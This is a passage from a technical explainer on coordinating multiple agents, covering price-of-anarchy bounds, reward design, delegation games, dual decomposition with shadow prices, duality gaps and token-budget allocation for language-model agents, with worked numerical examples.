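1. Start from an equilibrium. Its total is at least the sum of the agents' payoffs there.
2. For each agent, imagine that it alone switches to its part in the optimal plan while the others stay put. At an equilibrium no agent gains from this, so the equilibrium total is also at least the sum of these imagined payoffs.
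3. Show from the structure of the problem that the imagined payoffs add up to at least λ times the optimal total minus μ times the current total, for some fixed numbers λ and μ. Rearranging, the equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum.

When agents minimize costs instead of maximizing payoffs, the cost at equilibrium is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimal cost. For linear delays and a few large agents, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work, which gives the 5/2 bound.

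The argument uses the equilibrium only in step 2, to show that no agent would do better by switching to its part in the optimal plan. Even if the agents never reach an equilibrium, the bound holds for the average total as long as each agent does about as well over many rounds as it would have done by always playing that part. Many simple learning methods meet this condition. The extension matters in practice because some problems have no stable set of definite choices, and in others finding one is computationally intractable.

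Vetta's valid utility games, introduced in 2002, are a broad class of games in which agents choose items from a common set, such as sites for facilities, and the total value depends on which items anyone has chosen. When no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, the total is at least half the best possible. This guarantee requires that adding an item never lowers the total, and that each addition is worth less the more there is already. Each agent's payoff must also be at least its marginal contribution, the amount by which the total would drop without it, and the payoffs must add up to no more than the total.

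In step 3, an agent in these games that switches to its part of the optimal plan receives at least the value its new items add to the others' current choices. Because of diminishing returns, those items would add no more than this to a larger collection, made up of everything now chosen plus the optimal choices of the agents before it in some fixed order. Summed over the agents, the additions to these larger collections equal the value of all current and optimal choices together, minus the current total. That is at least the optimal total minus the current one, so λ and μ are both 1 and every equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimum.

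### Choosing what to reward

Designers of software agents can choose the agents' objectives. In *Distributed Welfare Games*, Marden and Wierman (2013) treat choosing a utility function for each agent as a central step in designing such systems. In a simple case, several agents search data sources, and the total is the combined value of all sources that at least one agent searches, so duplicate searches add nothing.

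One way to reward agents is by equal shares, dividing the value of each source equally among the agents that search it. Another is to give each agent a reward equal to its marginal contribution, which researchers in multi-agent learning call a difference reward. An agent then gets the full value of a source that only it searches and nothing for one that another agent also searches.

Either rule can produce less than the best possible total, even with only two agents. Suppose agent 2 can search only source A, worth 1, while agent 1 can choose between A and source B, worth 0.49. With equal shares, agent 1 chooses A because half its value is 0.5, and the total is 1 instead of 1.49. With difference rewards, agent 1 chooses B in this case.

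Now suppose B is worth 0.99 and agent 2 can choose between A and a source C, worth 0.01. If agent 1 starts on A and agent 2 on C, difference rewards keep them there, because moving would cut agent 1's reward from 1 to 0.99 and agent 2's from 0.01 to 0. Their total is 1.01, while the maximum is 1.99. Under equal shares, agent 2 moves to A to get half its value, agent 1 then moves to B, and they reach the maximum.

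Rewarding both agents with the whole total would not have helped in the second case. A difference reward is the total minus what the others would achieve without the agent, and the agent's own choice doesn't affect the part subtracted. The two kinds of reward therefore lead to the same choices, and agents that care only about the common good can still get stuck at half the best possible total. Their choices are then person-by-person optimal, meaning that no agent can raise the total by changing only its own choice, even though a better joint plan exists.

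A designed rule can do better in the worst case than either. *Covering Games* (Gairing, 2010) derives the rule with the best worst case when the reward for an item depends only on how many agents chose it. The table gives each agent's reward as a fraction of the item's value, and the minimum share of the optimum that every equilibrium achieves, regardless of the number of agents.

| Rule | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | Guaranteed share |
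|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Gairing's rule | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 63% |

The 63% is 1 − 1/e, and no rule of this kind guarantees more. It is also the most that a fast centralised algorithm can guarantee when all agents have the same options, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. A broad agent with limited computing time would therefore have no better guarantee on the hardest cases, although it might do much better on ordinary ones.

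Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, extended this to any total that is a sum of separate amounts from each resource, where each amount depends on how many agents use the resource. They showed that finding the best rule is a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly, with one more unknown than there are agents. They also found that smoothness arguments give needlessly weak bounds unless the agents' rewards add up to the total, which equal shares is the only rule to guarantee. Rewards must add up when they are money to be divided, but this matters little when they are scores inside a program. *Compensation Design* (2026) considers real payments that must stay within a budget when agents have private costs of taking part, and shows that the standard sharing rule may then leave no equilibrium in which agents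 choose without randomising.

Good guarantees depend on diminishing returns. In one example, 20 agents can each work on a private project worth 1 or join a common project worth the square of the number who join. The total would be 400 if everyone joined. But the first agent to join would earn only 1, the same as on its private project, so the agents can all stay put for a total of 20. Paccagnan and Marden (2018) proved in Part II of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* that equal sharing is an optimal rule for totals with increasing returns, but in this example it guarantees only 5% of the best total. Changing how the agents share the common project's value cannot fix the problem, because nobody joins the project in the first place.

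The best rule also depends on which agents can observe each other. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh, 2026) extends the linear program to agents that see only some of the others' choices. For the data-source problem, marginal contribution gives the best possible guarantee under many of these patterns of information, although Gairing's rule beats it when every agent sees all the others. With increasing returns, the best design assumes no communication, whatever the agents can actually see. A designer who changes what agents can see may therefore need to change the agents' objectives too.

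### Guarantees and typical losses

A price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium of the worst problem in a class, so an organisation may lose much less on the problems it actually faces. Paccagnan and Marden tested this on 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose one of two targets and hit it with probability 0.8. For every problem they found the worst equilibrium and the optimum by exhaustive search. Equal shares guarantees 57% of the optimum here, marginal contribution 56% and the best designed rule 69%. The worst results in the sample were 74%, 72% and 80% respectively. Under equal shares, the guarantee allows a loss of 43%, but no problem in the sample lost more than 26%.

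The guarantee doesn't require the designer to know how many agents or resources there will be, or which options each agent will have. Paccagnan and colleagues assume the designer knows only how the value of a resource depends on the number of agents using it. Someone who writes standing instructions for agents before knowing their tasks is in much the same position. The results from the random sample lack this generality because they depend on how the researchers drew the problems.

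So the guarantee gives the minimum performance, but it is a poor estimate of the loss on a particular task. It can still be a good way to choose between objectives. The rule with the best guarantee also had the highest worst-case result in the random sample, and for any threshold up to 95% of the optimum, it fell below that threshold less often. In a larger test, 100 network nodes chose which of 1,000 data items to store, and the designed rule served more requests than equal shares did, both on average and in the worst cases. The theory doesn't ensure this, since a rule that protects against rare disasters could have done worse on ordinary problems.

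### Rewards that agents can learn from

The analysis so far assumes that agents know how to pursue their objectives. Agents that learn by trial and error have to discover this from their rewards, which is hard when the reward depends on the whole team's result. Suppose 100 agents each make a contribution that varies independently from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. The total then has a standard deviation of 10, so an agent that judges a change in its behaviour by the total needs 100 times as many trials to measure the effect as precisely as it could from its own contribution.

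In *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved a general version of this. In the worst case, algorithms that learn only from a global reward need a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of agents. They also described a class of algorithms that use local rewards and need a number of trials that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. A narrower objective can thus reduce execution loss by more than it adds in objective loss. In the two-agent problem, leaving out the coupling term loses 0.33. If agents that learn from the joint payoff are still 0.5 short of the best rule when training ends, and agents with the simpler targets have mastered them, the agents with the simpler targets perform better, though the order would reverse with unlimited training.

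Difference rewards avoid some of this conflict. They subtract from the total whatever the agent cannot influence, which removes much of the noise without changing which choices are optimal. But someone has to work out what the total would have been without the agent, which requires a model of the task or additional runs.

Kwon and colleagues tested a different method, in which agents keep their original objectives but learn how much weight to put on each other's results. In a traffic simulation, they trained one system to minimise commuting time and another to minimise commuting time plus inequality between drivers. The second system produced shorter commutes. In a more complex environment, training on a modified goal led to better results on the original goal when the agents met unfamiliar partners. These are isolated cases, and the method has clear limits, since mixing agents' rewards in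 fixed proportions changes nothing if they all already share one objective.

### Separating wrong aims from limited ability

A group of agents may do badly because of their aims, their competence, or the way they work together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a model that separates these causes. In the model, several people, called principals, each delegate all their decisions to their own agent, and the agents' joint choices determine how well every principal does. An organisation with a single goal roughly fits the model if each part of that goal is treated as a principal.

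In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the motorway, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3, and if both choose the beach road, the reduction is 2. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, the average would be 4. If the passengers have exactly the same preferences as their cars, both cars are perfectly obedient and competent, yet the passengers still get a quarter less than the best average. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in other games of this kind the loss can come arbitrarily close to the largest possible.

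They define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after adjusting both to a common scale. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0.
- Individual capability is the share of the available range, from its worst possible response to its best, that an agent achieves given what the others do.
- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to the preferences of an imaginary agent that cares about their combined welfare.
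- Collective capability is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best achievable welfare that the agents manage to close by cooperating.

Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' average loss:

loss ≤ misaligned aims + individual errors + failure to cooperate + a remainder

The term for misaligned aims is zero if every agent wants what its principal wants. The term for errors is the drop from the worst equilibrium to the worst outcome that errors of the given size could produce. The cooperation term is the part of the gap above the worst equilibrium that the agents fail to close. For the two cars, the aims and errors terms are zero and the cooperation term is 4 − 3 = 1, which equals the loss. If they could close half the gap, for example by taking turns on the motorway in some weeks, the cooperation term would fall to 0.5.

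The remainder covers differences in scale. Suppose the workshop's two agents cooperate to maximise the sum of their scores, but one scores savings in cents and the other scores overtime profit in dollars. Each agent wants the right thing, yet together they will sacrifice up to 100 dollars of profit for every dollar saved on steel. Individual alignment does not reflect this mismatch, because rescaling a score leaves an agent's own preferences unchanged.

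The errors term roughly corresponds to execution loss, as defined earlier, and the other terms together roughly correspond to objective loss. The match is not exact because the theorem gives an upper limit, not a breakdown of the loss. Errors can also interact. For any error rate, however small, there is a game in which perfect play gives every agent its ideal result but agents with that error rate can end up close to their worst result. In many other games, the same error rate does far less damage.

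Sourbut and colleagues checked the theory on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, varying one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The limits became looser in larger games and when the other measures were lower.

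They also tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play in 100 random games. Alignment was much easier to estimate, because it only requires comparing the scores of agents and principals on outcomes that occurred. To judge capability, an observer must know what better or worse choices would have produced, and agents of fixed ability may never make those choices. An observer who sees the agents only as a group also cannot separate individual skill from skill at cooperation, so the proposed estimates also use observations of agents acting alone.

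## Can prices and budgets make local objectives add up to the global one?

When agents affect each other only by using the same limited resource, putting a price on that resource can lead each agent to do its part in the best joint plan while pursuing its own objective. The designer then doesn't have to include the agents' effects on each other in their objectives. Prices work less well when jobs can't be divided, and a fixed price can't give an agent information it lacks.

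### A price for shared capacity

Suppose two agents share 4 units of computing capacity. Agent 1 produces a value of 10·x1 − x1² from x1 units, and agent 2 produces 6·x2 − x2² from x2 units. The total value is separable, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one agent's choice. The agents affect each other only through the limit x1 + x2 ≤ 4.

In *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) explain how to solve such problems by dual decomposition. A coordinator, meaning an agent or program that assigns work, sets prices or passes messages among narrower agents, replaces the constraint with a price p per unit. This gives the Lagrangian:

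L = (10·x1 − x1²) + (6·x2 − x2²) − p·(x1 + x2 − 4)

Grouping the terms by agent gives

L = (10·x1 − x1² − p·x1) + (6·x2 − x2² − p·x2) + 4p

Each bracket contains only one agent's choice. At a given price, each agent can therefore maximise its own bracket without knowing anything about the other:

x1 = (10 − p)/2 and x2 = (6 − p)/2

An agent demands nothing if its formula gives a negative number. The coordinator adds up the demands, then raises the price if they exceed 4 and lowers it if they fall short:

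new p = p + s·(x1 + x2 − 4)

The step size s controls how strongly the price reacts. With s = 0.5 and a starting price of zero, the rounds go as follows.

| Price | Agent 1's demand | Agent 2's demand | Total demand | Upper bound on the total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 34 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 28 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 26.5 |
| 3.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 26.125 |
| 4 (limit) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 26 |

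The price settles at 4, where agent 1 uses 3 units and agent 2 uses 1, for a total value of 21 + 5 = 26. Equal quotas of 2 units would give 16 + 8 = 24.

The last column shows the maximum of the Lagrangian at each price. For any plan within the capacity, x1 + x2 − 4 is zero or negative, so subtracting p times that amount never lowers the plan's value. The maximum is therefore never below the best achievable total, and it can be used to estimate that total in advance.

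The final price is the shadow price, which is the value of one more unit of a shared resource. Agents are charged this price so that their local choices reflect that value. *Allocation of Fungible Resources via a Fast, Scalable Price Discovery Method* (2021) defines it as the rate at which the best total rises with the resource limit. That rate applies only to small changes. A whole fifth unit would raise the total by 3.5, because the price falls from 4 to 3 as that unit is added.

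The coordinator could also adjust quotas, which Boyd and colleagues call primal decomposition. Each agent reports how much another unit of capacity would be worth, and the coordinator moves capacity to the agent reporting the higher value. With equal quotas, agent 1 reports 6 and agent 2 reports 2, so the coordinator moves capacity to agent 1 until both report 4. The plans stay within the capacity limit in every round, whereas those produced by the price method exceed it in the early rounds.

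The plan matches what a broad agent would choose, even though neither agent learns the other's value function. Groves and Radner's managers had only one exchange of prices and demands. Here the exchange continues until demand equals supply, which removes the restriction loss as well as the objective loss.

Dual decomposition loses nothing if the problem is convex and separable and meets a regularity condition. Convexity requires that no agent has increasing returns and that any mixture of two permitted choices is also permitted. *Fast Inexact Decomposition Algorithms For Large-Scale Separable Convex Optimization* (2012) uses the standard regularity condition, Slater's condition, which roughly requires that some plan satisfy the constraints with room to spare, as using 1 unit each does here. Under these conditions, the lowest upper bound equals the best total, but the right price may still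 not determine the plan. If every unit were worth exactly 5 to both agents, then at a price of 5 each would do equally well with any amount, and someone would have to tell them how to split the capacity.

### Jobs that cannot be divided

Now suppose a job is worth 9 if it gets 3 units at once and nothing if it gets fewer. Two such jobs share 5 units, so only one can run and the best total is 9. Both jobs are worth running at any price below 3 per unit, which makes demand 6 units, and demand is zero at any price above 3. The lowest upper bound on the total is 15, at a price of exactly 3, where neither job makes a surplus and the 5 units are worth 3 each.

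The difference of 6 between the true optimum and the bound obtained by replacing shared constraints with prices is called the duality gap. The bound of 15 is what the jobs could earn if they could be split, with all of one job and two thirds of the other running. With 100 jobs and 250 units, 83 jobs can run and earn 747, while the bound is 750, so the gap falls from 40% of the bound to 0.4%.

At a price of 3, a coordinator that can tell one job to run and the other to wait still achieves the optimum of 9, so the duality gap does not by itself reduce performance. If the coordinator can only announce prices, either no jobs run or more run than the capacity allows.

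The Shapley–Folkman theorem explains why the gap matters less with more jobs. Each job either runs, using 3 units of capacity and earning 9, or doesn't run, using no capacity and earning nothing. On a graph of capacity against value, these options are two points, and allowing fractions of a job fills in the line between them. The theorem implies that any total achievable with fractions is also achievable with at most two fractional jobs, one for each dimension of the graph, while the rest run completely or not at all. Here one is enough, since 83 whole jobs and a third of another reach the bound of 750. When there are many whole jobs, dropping the fractional one loses only a small share of the total value.

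In 1976, Aubin and Ekeland used this theorem to bound the duality gap. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) gives their result as

gap ≤ min(m + 1, n)·ρ

where m is the number of shared constraints, n is the number of agents, and ρ is the most that allowing fractions could add to any one agent's value at a given amount of resource. For these jobs ρ is 9, because with just under 3 units a real job earns nothing and a divisible one would earn almost 9. The bound on the gap is therefore 18. The 2014 paper also proves a tighter version, which gives 9 when there is one shared constraint. A single job with 2.9 units comes close to that limit, with an optimum of 0 and a bound of 8.7.

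Once there are more agents than shared constraints, adding agents does not raise this limit on the gap. The total value usually grows with the number of agents, so the percentage gap shrinks, although *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) notes that the error in the classic analysis does not vanish in absolute size. The result is much less reassuring when 100 agents share 60 constraints, such as access to many different tools and reviewers. The result also shows only that a good plan exists. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) points out that the original proof gives no way to construct one, and develops a method that does.

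### What a constant charge can correct

In the earlier two-agent problem, the coupling is in the joint payoff and there is no shared limit. A charge can still correct the agents' objectives. Suppose each agent sees only its own condition, counts only its own terms and pays c per unit of action. Agent 1 then maximises 2·t1·a1 − a1² − c·a1, which gives

a1 = t1 − c/2

With a charge of 2/3, each agent chooses its condition minus 1/3. This is the best private rule, so the joint payoff rises from 3 to 3.33 and the objective loss disappears. The charges only adjust the agents' scores, so they do not reduce the joint payoff. The right charge is the average harm that an extra unit of one agent's action does through the coupling term. That harm is 2q times the other agent's average action, or 2 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 2/3.

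The charge removes none of the restriction loss of 0.67, because a constant cannot tell agent 1 anything about t2. When each condition is either 0 or 2, the charges on agent 1 that would reproduce the full-information plan are:

| Conditions (t1, t2) | Charge on agent 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | −4/3 (a subsidy) |
| 0 and 2 | 8/3 |
| 2 and 2 | 4/3 |

These charges average exactly 2/3, but only a coordinator that knew both conditions could set them.

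The workshop's budget works the same way. On a Monday, the money is worth an average of 2,000 dollars to the scheduling agent, which has an even chance of receiving a 4,000-dollar rush order. If the purchasing agent has to pay 2,000 to use the money, bulk steel worth 1,500 is no longer worth buying. The weekly average rises from 1,750 to 2,000, which recovers the objective loss of 250 but not the restriction loss of 375. A coordinator with notice of rush orders by Monday could charge 4,000 when one was coming and nothing otherwise, and the workshop would earn the full average of 2,375.

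A constant charge is enough in the two-agent problem only because the conditions are independent. If their correlation is 0.8, a high t1 suggests that t2 is also high, and the best private rule raises a1 by only 0.71 for each unit of t1. As with Groves and Radner's managers, a constant charge cannot correct the strength of the response, so about 0.23 of the 0.56 loss in the objective remains. Removing it requires a charge that rises with the size of the action. *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, by the economist Martin Weitzman, studies schedules of this kind, which pay each firm according to its own actions even though the benefits depend on what all the firms do.

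### Prices or quantities

A coordinator may have time for only one instruction, which agents must follow while conditions change. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman compared two such instructions: produce a fixed amount, or produce whatever is most profitable at a fixed price. The producer knows its true costs when it acts, but the centre knew only their average when it gave the instruction. If costs and benefits are approximately quadratic, the average advantage of the price is

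Δ = σ²·(B″ + C″) / (2·C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output, and B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes with output. B″ is negative when returns diminish.

A producer facing a fixed price produces less when its marginal cost turns out high and more when it turns out low. Compared with a fixed quantity, this saves an average of σ²/(2·C″) in costs, where σ² is the variance of marginal cost and C″ is the slope of marginal cost. But the varying output reduces the average benefit by −B″·σ²/(2·C″²), where B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. The price is better when marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls. For example, with σ² = 4 and C″ = 2, the price is better by 0.5 if B″ is −1, and the fixed quantity is better by 2 if B″ is −6.

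More producers make prices work better relative to fixed quantities, as long as the producers' costs vary independently. If ten producers divide the same work, increases by some partly offset cuts by others, so total output is steadier. In the second case, where B″ is −6, the price is then better than the fixed quantity by 0.7. If all ten producers have the same cost shocks, the fixed quantity keeps its advantage of 2.

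A hard capacity limit is an extreme case of a sharply curved benefit, because exceeding it even slightly can cause a failure. Weitzman favoured fixed quantities for closely coordinated production. If a factory runs short of a specialised ball bearing, every later stage that needs it stands idle, and the loss far exceeds the value of the missing parts. He also noted that fixing the total by command and using prices to divide it can combine the advantages of both methods, as in the capacity example above.

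Weitzman also rejected the common argument that prices are better because they require less information. In principle, finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right quantities. Firms rarely used internal prices to allocate resources, and Ford and General Motors had both dropped limited trials of them. Those firms relied on human managers and slow accounting, so their experience may not apply to software that can exchange prices many times a second.

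### Penalties for leaving the current plan

If both agents value every unit at exactly 5, a small price change can swing demand sharply, since each agent demands all 4 units at 4.9 and none at 5.1. Augmented Lagrangian methods reduce this instability by adding a penalty that grows with the square of any violation of the shared constraint. But the squared term contains the product of the two agents' choices, so the agents can no longer optimise separately. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) addresses this by having agents update in turn, or respond to a common plan from the previous round. Boyd, in *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, describes the aim as letting agents solve a large problem together by exchanging relatively small messages.

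Suppose each agent currently has 2 units and is penalized by half the squared difference between its request and that amount. At a price of 4.9, it requests 2.1 units instead of 4. According to lecture notes by Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021), if the functions are convex and there is no duality gap, the choices get closer and closer to satisfying the constraint and the total value approaches the optimum. The choices themselves may not converge without further assumptions. These guarantees do not cover indivisible jobs.

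*SOLID* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of ADMM to combine a language model that reads financial news with a conventional optimiser that uses past stock prices. In each round, both propose a portfolio, given the coordinator's prices and a penalty for departing from the current plan. The language model chooses among seven levels, from "Very Low" to "Very High", because such models are better at ranking than at calculation. In a test with 60 stocks over 2024, the combination finished with more money than either component alone. For the one stock the paper shows in detail, the two components agreed exactly in some months and only moved closer in others. The convergence theorem does not apply to a language model's choices, and one year of returns is weak evidence of better decisions.

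### Budgets that link decisions over time

Agents that act repeatedly may share a limit in every period but otherwise work independently. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (Ye, Zhu and Zhou, 2014) describes how putting a price on the shared limit splits such a problem into one small problem per agent and gives a bound on the best total value. For ten agents with five possible states each, the split turns one problem with 9,765,625 joint states into ten problems with five states each.

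The separate solutions may still break the limit in some periods, so the coordinator must turn them into a workable plan. Hawkins (2003), in *A Langrangian decomposition approach to weakly coupled dynamic optimization problems*, did this with integer programming, a method for choosing among all-or-nothing options. The resulting plans appeared close to optimal in applications that included queues, supply chains and online auctions. Adelman and Mersereau (2008), in *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, compared pricing with a second approach, which approximates the whole system's value as a sum of one function per agent. The second approach never gives a looser bound than pricing, because the pricing solution is itself such a sum, but it is usually harder to compute.

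*Decomposition of large-scale stochastic optimal control problems* (2009) shows that the best price can also change from stage to stage as information arrives. A coordinator that keeps one price throughout saves effort, but its agents respond too little when capacity becomes scarce.

### Dividing a language model's budget

Recent work with language models has mainly used prices to allocate tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each question the amount of computation that maximises expected accuracy minus the cost of that computation, using the same price for every question, so that each amount can be chosen separately.

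*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that extra tokens often achieve nothing until an answer passes a minimum length, after which accuracy rises quickly and then levels off. A hard question is therefore much like an indivisible job. The paper's system, CLEAR, predicts the minimum for each question, searches for the token price at which demand matches the budget, and gives no tokens to questions whose expected benefit is too small at that price. On a mostly easy set of 500 mathematics questions, with an average budget of 256 tokens per question, CLEAR answered 33% correctly, compared with 9% when every question had the same quota. With an average of 2,048 tokens, its advantage was at most 1.4 percentage points across four mixes of questions.

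Most of that gain did not depend on the exact price. A simple rule that skipped the harder half of the questions when tokens were scarce reached 31.6%. Allocating tokens by the true length of each solution reached 42.2%, so better predictions would have helped more than a better pricing rule.

The questions in that test were independent, but the steps of one job usually affect each other. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) divides a budget among agents that plan a program, break it into parts, write it and refine it. One version multiplies the quality of the four steps, so a failure in any step hurts the whole result. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the problem separable again. A language model estimates how quickly each step improves with spending, and a solver finds the common price.

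At half the usual spending on 150 programming tasks, this version kept 94.4% of the score achieved without a budget, compared with 88.1% when a language model chose the split directly. Equal division scored 5 to 6 percentage points lower than ZEBRA on these tasks but did just as well in a question-answering pipeline, where the steps needed similar amounts. Splitting the money in proportion to each step's usual spending came within about 1 point of ZEBRA on the programming tasks, but measuring that spending required earlier runs. ZEBRA's estimates cost extra, about a third of the budget when money was tight. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen charged that cost to the same tight budget in the question-answering test, ZEBRA's advantage over the language model's direct split was no longer statistically significant. The tests mainly used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are far behind current models.

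*CLAUSE* (2025) sets separate prices for tokens, delay and the amount of a knowledge graph that its agents explore, and adjusts them during training. These prices control average use, so a single task can still exceed a limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026) reports that language models often exceed tight token limits set only in a prompt, which adds execution loss unless the surrounding software enforces the limit.

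### Early stopping, outdated prices and false reports

If the coordinator in the capacity example stops at a price of 3, the agents demand 5 units, but only 4 exist. Boyd and colleagues suggest a repair that, with two agents, takes half the excess from each. This gives 3 and 1, which is the best plan, but the repair finds it only because the two value functions have the same curvature. In general the repaired plan will fall somewhat short. The coordinator can still compare the repaired plan's value with the upper bound, here 26.5, and decide whether to run more rounds. More rounds do not always help. With a step size of 2, the price ends up alternating between 2 and 6.

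Outdated prices can be worse than fixed quotas. Suppose that on quiet days the two agents' values drop to 4x − x² and 2x − x². They would then use only 3 of the 4 units, so the right price is zero and the total is 5. If the busy-day price of 4 still applies, neither agent uses anything and the total falls to zero. If the price is zero on a busy day, the agents demand 8 units. If agent 2 takes 3 first, the total is 18 instead of 26. Equal quotas of 2 would earn 24 on busy days and the full 5 on quiet ones.

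Agents that care about their own surplus can also gain by misreporting. At the correct price of 4, agent 1 gets a value of 21 and pays 12, for a surplus of 9. If it reports agent 2's value function as its own, the price settles at 2 and each gets 2 units. Agent 1's surplus rises to 12, but the total value drops from 26 to 24. Agents gain very little this way when there are many of them, since each one hardly affects the price. With 50 agents of each kind sharing 200 units, an agent gains less than 0.001 from its best false report. Quotas don't solve the problem, because an agent that pays nothing for capacity can gain by exaggerating its needs. Weitzman observed that producers have reason to distort their reports under either system, but can hide little once the centre observes their real output and costs.

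Prices can also allocate resources poorly when agents pay from fixed allowances. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), language agents bid for the right to send messages, and training encourages them to bid each message's expected contribution. An agent may bid less than that if its allowance is too small. In the capacity example, if agent 1 can spend at most 2 and agent 2 has plenty, the price settles at about 1.24 and agent 1 gets only 1.6 units. The total value is then 22.2, less than under equal quotas. *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective* (Weitzman, 1974) similarly concludes that prices distribute scarce goods better when needs vary widely, while rationing does better when incomes are unequal.

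### Coupling without a shared resource

Agents that never compete for a resource can depend on each other in other ways. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) notes that language-model agents working on parts of one task often interact through shared variables and common interfaces. Suppose two coding agents have to use the same data format. Format A is worth 5 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, format B is worth 4 and 5, and the program fails if they choose differently. They reach the best total, 9, if they both choose the same format, but a price on tokens or computing time does not help them agree on which one.

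Dual decomposition can put a price on disagreement between the agents. Each agent gets its own copy of the format choice, and the coordinator charges agent 1 for choosing A while paying agent 2 the same amount for choosing A. At a price of 1, the upper bound is 9, so there is no duality gap. But both agents are then indifferent between the formats, so they can still choose different ones. A direct instruction to use format A would solve the problem.

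Prices on disagreement work better for values that agents can adjust gradually, such as a delivery date, than for choices between incompatible designs. Each extra link also needs its own price and more messages, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) counts waiting time and the work of aligning formats as part of the price of communication. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* instead lets the coordinator choose how to divide the task. Its lower bound on the system's performance falls as subtasks become more coupled, so a division that gives each agent slightly less suitable work can still be better if it leaves fewer links between subtasks.

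## Which tasks can be divided with little loss?

A task divides well when the strong links fall inside the parts and only weak ones connect them. The economist Herbert Simon called systems with this structure nearly decomposable. Simon and Albert Ando worked out the mathematics in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), and Simon applied the idea to organisations and living things in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

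### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon's illustration was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the temperature gap between two cubicles in the same room halves every hour, while the gap between two rooms shrinks by 1% an hour. After five hours, the cubicles differ by 3% of their original gap, but the rooms still differ by 95% of theirs. Someone who controls the heater in one cubicle for the next hour can ignore the other room. Over a week the other room matters, but only through its average temperature, because its cubicles even out within hours.

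Simon and Ando showed that in nearly decomposable systems, each part behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it depends on the other parts only through totals or averages. An agent in charge of one part can therefore make short-run decisions locally and needs only an occasional summary of the rest.

The quadratic payoff used earlier shows how much the position of the boundary matters. Suppose a job involves four actions, each with its own condition, and the conditions are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The coupling is 0.5 between actions 1 and 2 and between actions 3 and 4, and 0.05 between every other pair. Each agent sees only the conditions for its own actions, so an agent that controls all four sees all the conditions. Its average payoff is 1/1.6 + 1/1.4 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.5, the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of the matrix with 1 on its diagonal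 and the couplings elsewhere.

| Who controls what | Average payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent controls all four actions | 5.339 | |
| One agent controls 1 and 2, another 3 and 4 | 5.333 | 0.1% |
| One agent controls 1 and 3, another 2 and 4 | 4.010 | 24.9% |
| Four agents control one action each | 4.000 | 25.1% |

Two agents with the wrong pairs of actions do hardly better than four agents with one action each.

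Parts of a task that rarely interact can still be strongly linked, because the strength of a link is measured by its effect on the payoff. The workshop's two agents need the same money in only one week out of four, but separating them causes a restriction loss of $375 out of $2,375.

### Adapting to local conditions and coordinating with others

Often the best choice for one part would fit badly with the rest. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, modelled a firm with two divisions, such as a multinational that can tailor a product to each region or save money with a common design. If d1 and d2 are the divisions' decisions and t1 is the first division's local condition, that division loses

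(d1 − t1)² + w·(d1 − d2)²

The first term is the cost of adapting badly to local conditions, and the second is the cost of failing to match the other division. The parameter w measures how much coordination matters. Each division's manager sees only the local condition and gives the division's own profit a weight between 0.5 (both divisions count equally) and 1 (only its own counts).

Under centralisation, the managers report to a headquarters, which makes both decisions to maximise total profit. Under decentralisation, the managers exchange messages and each makes one decision. Nobody can verify what the managers say in either case.

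If managers reported honestly, headquarters would find the best plan. But they know that it will compromise between the divisions, so they exaggerate. If w is 1 and managers care only about their own divisions, each would like headquarters to believe that local conditions are 50% more extreme than they are. At a w of 10, this rises to 91%. Headquarters expects the exaggeration, so it can infer the true conditions only roughly from the reports. When managers report to each other instead, the exaggeration they would like the other to believe falls from 200% at a w of 1 to 110% at a w of 10, because a manager who needs to match the other division gives more weight to the other manager's report.

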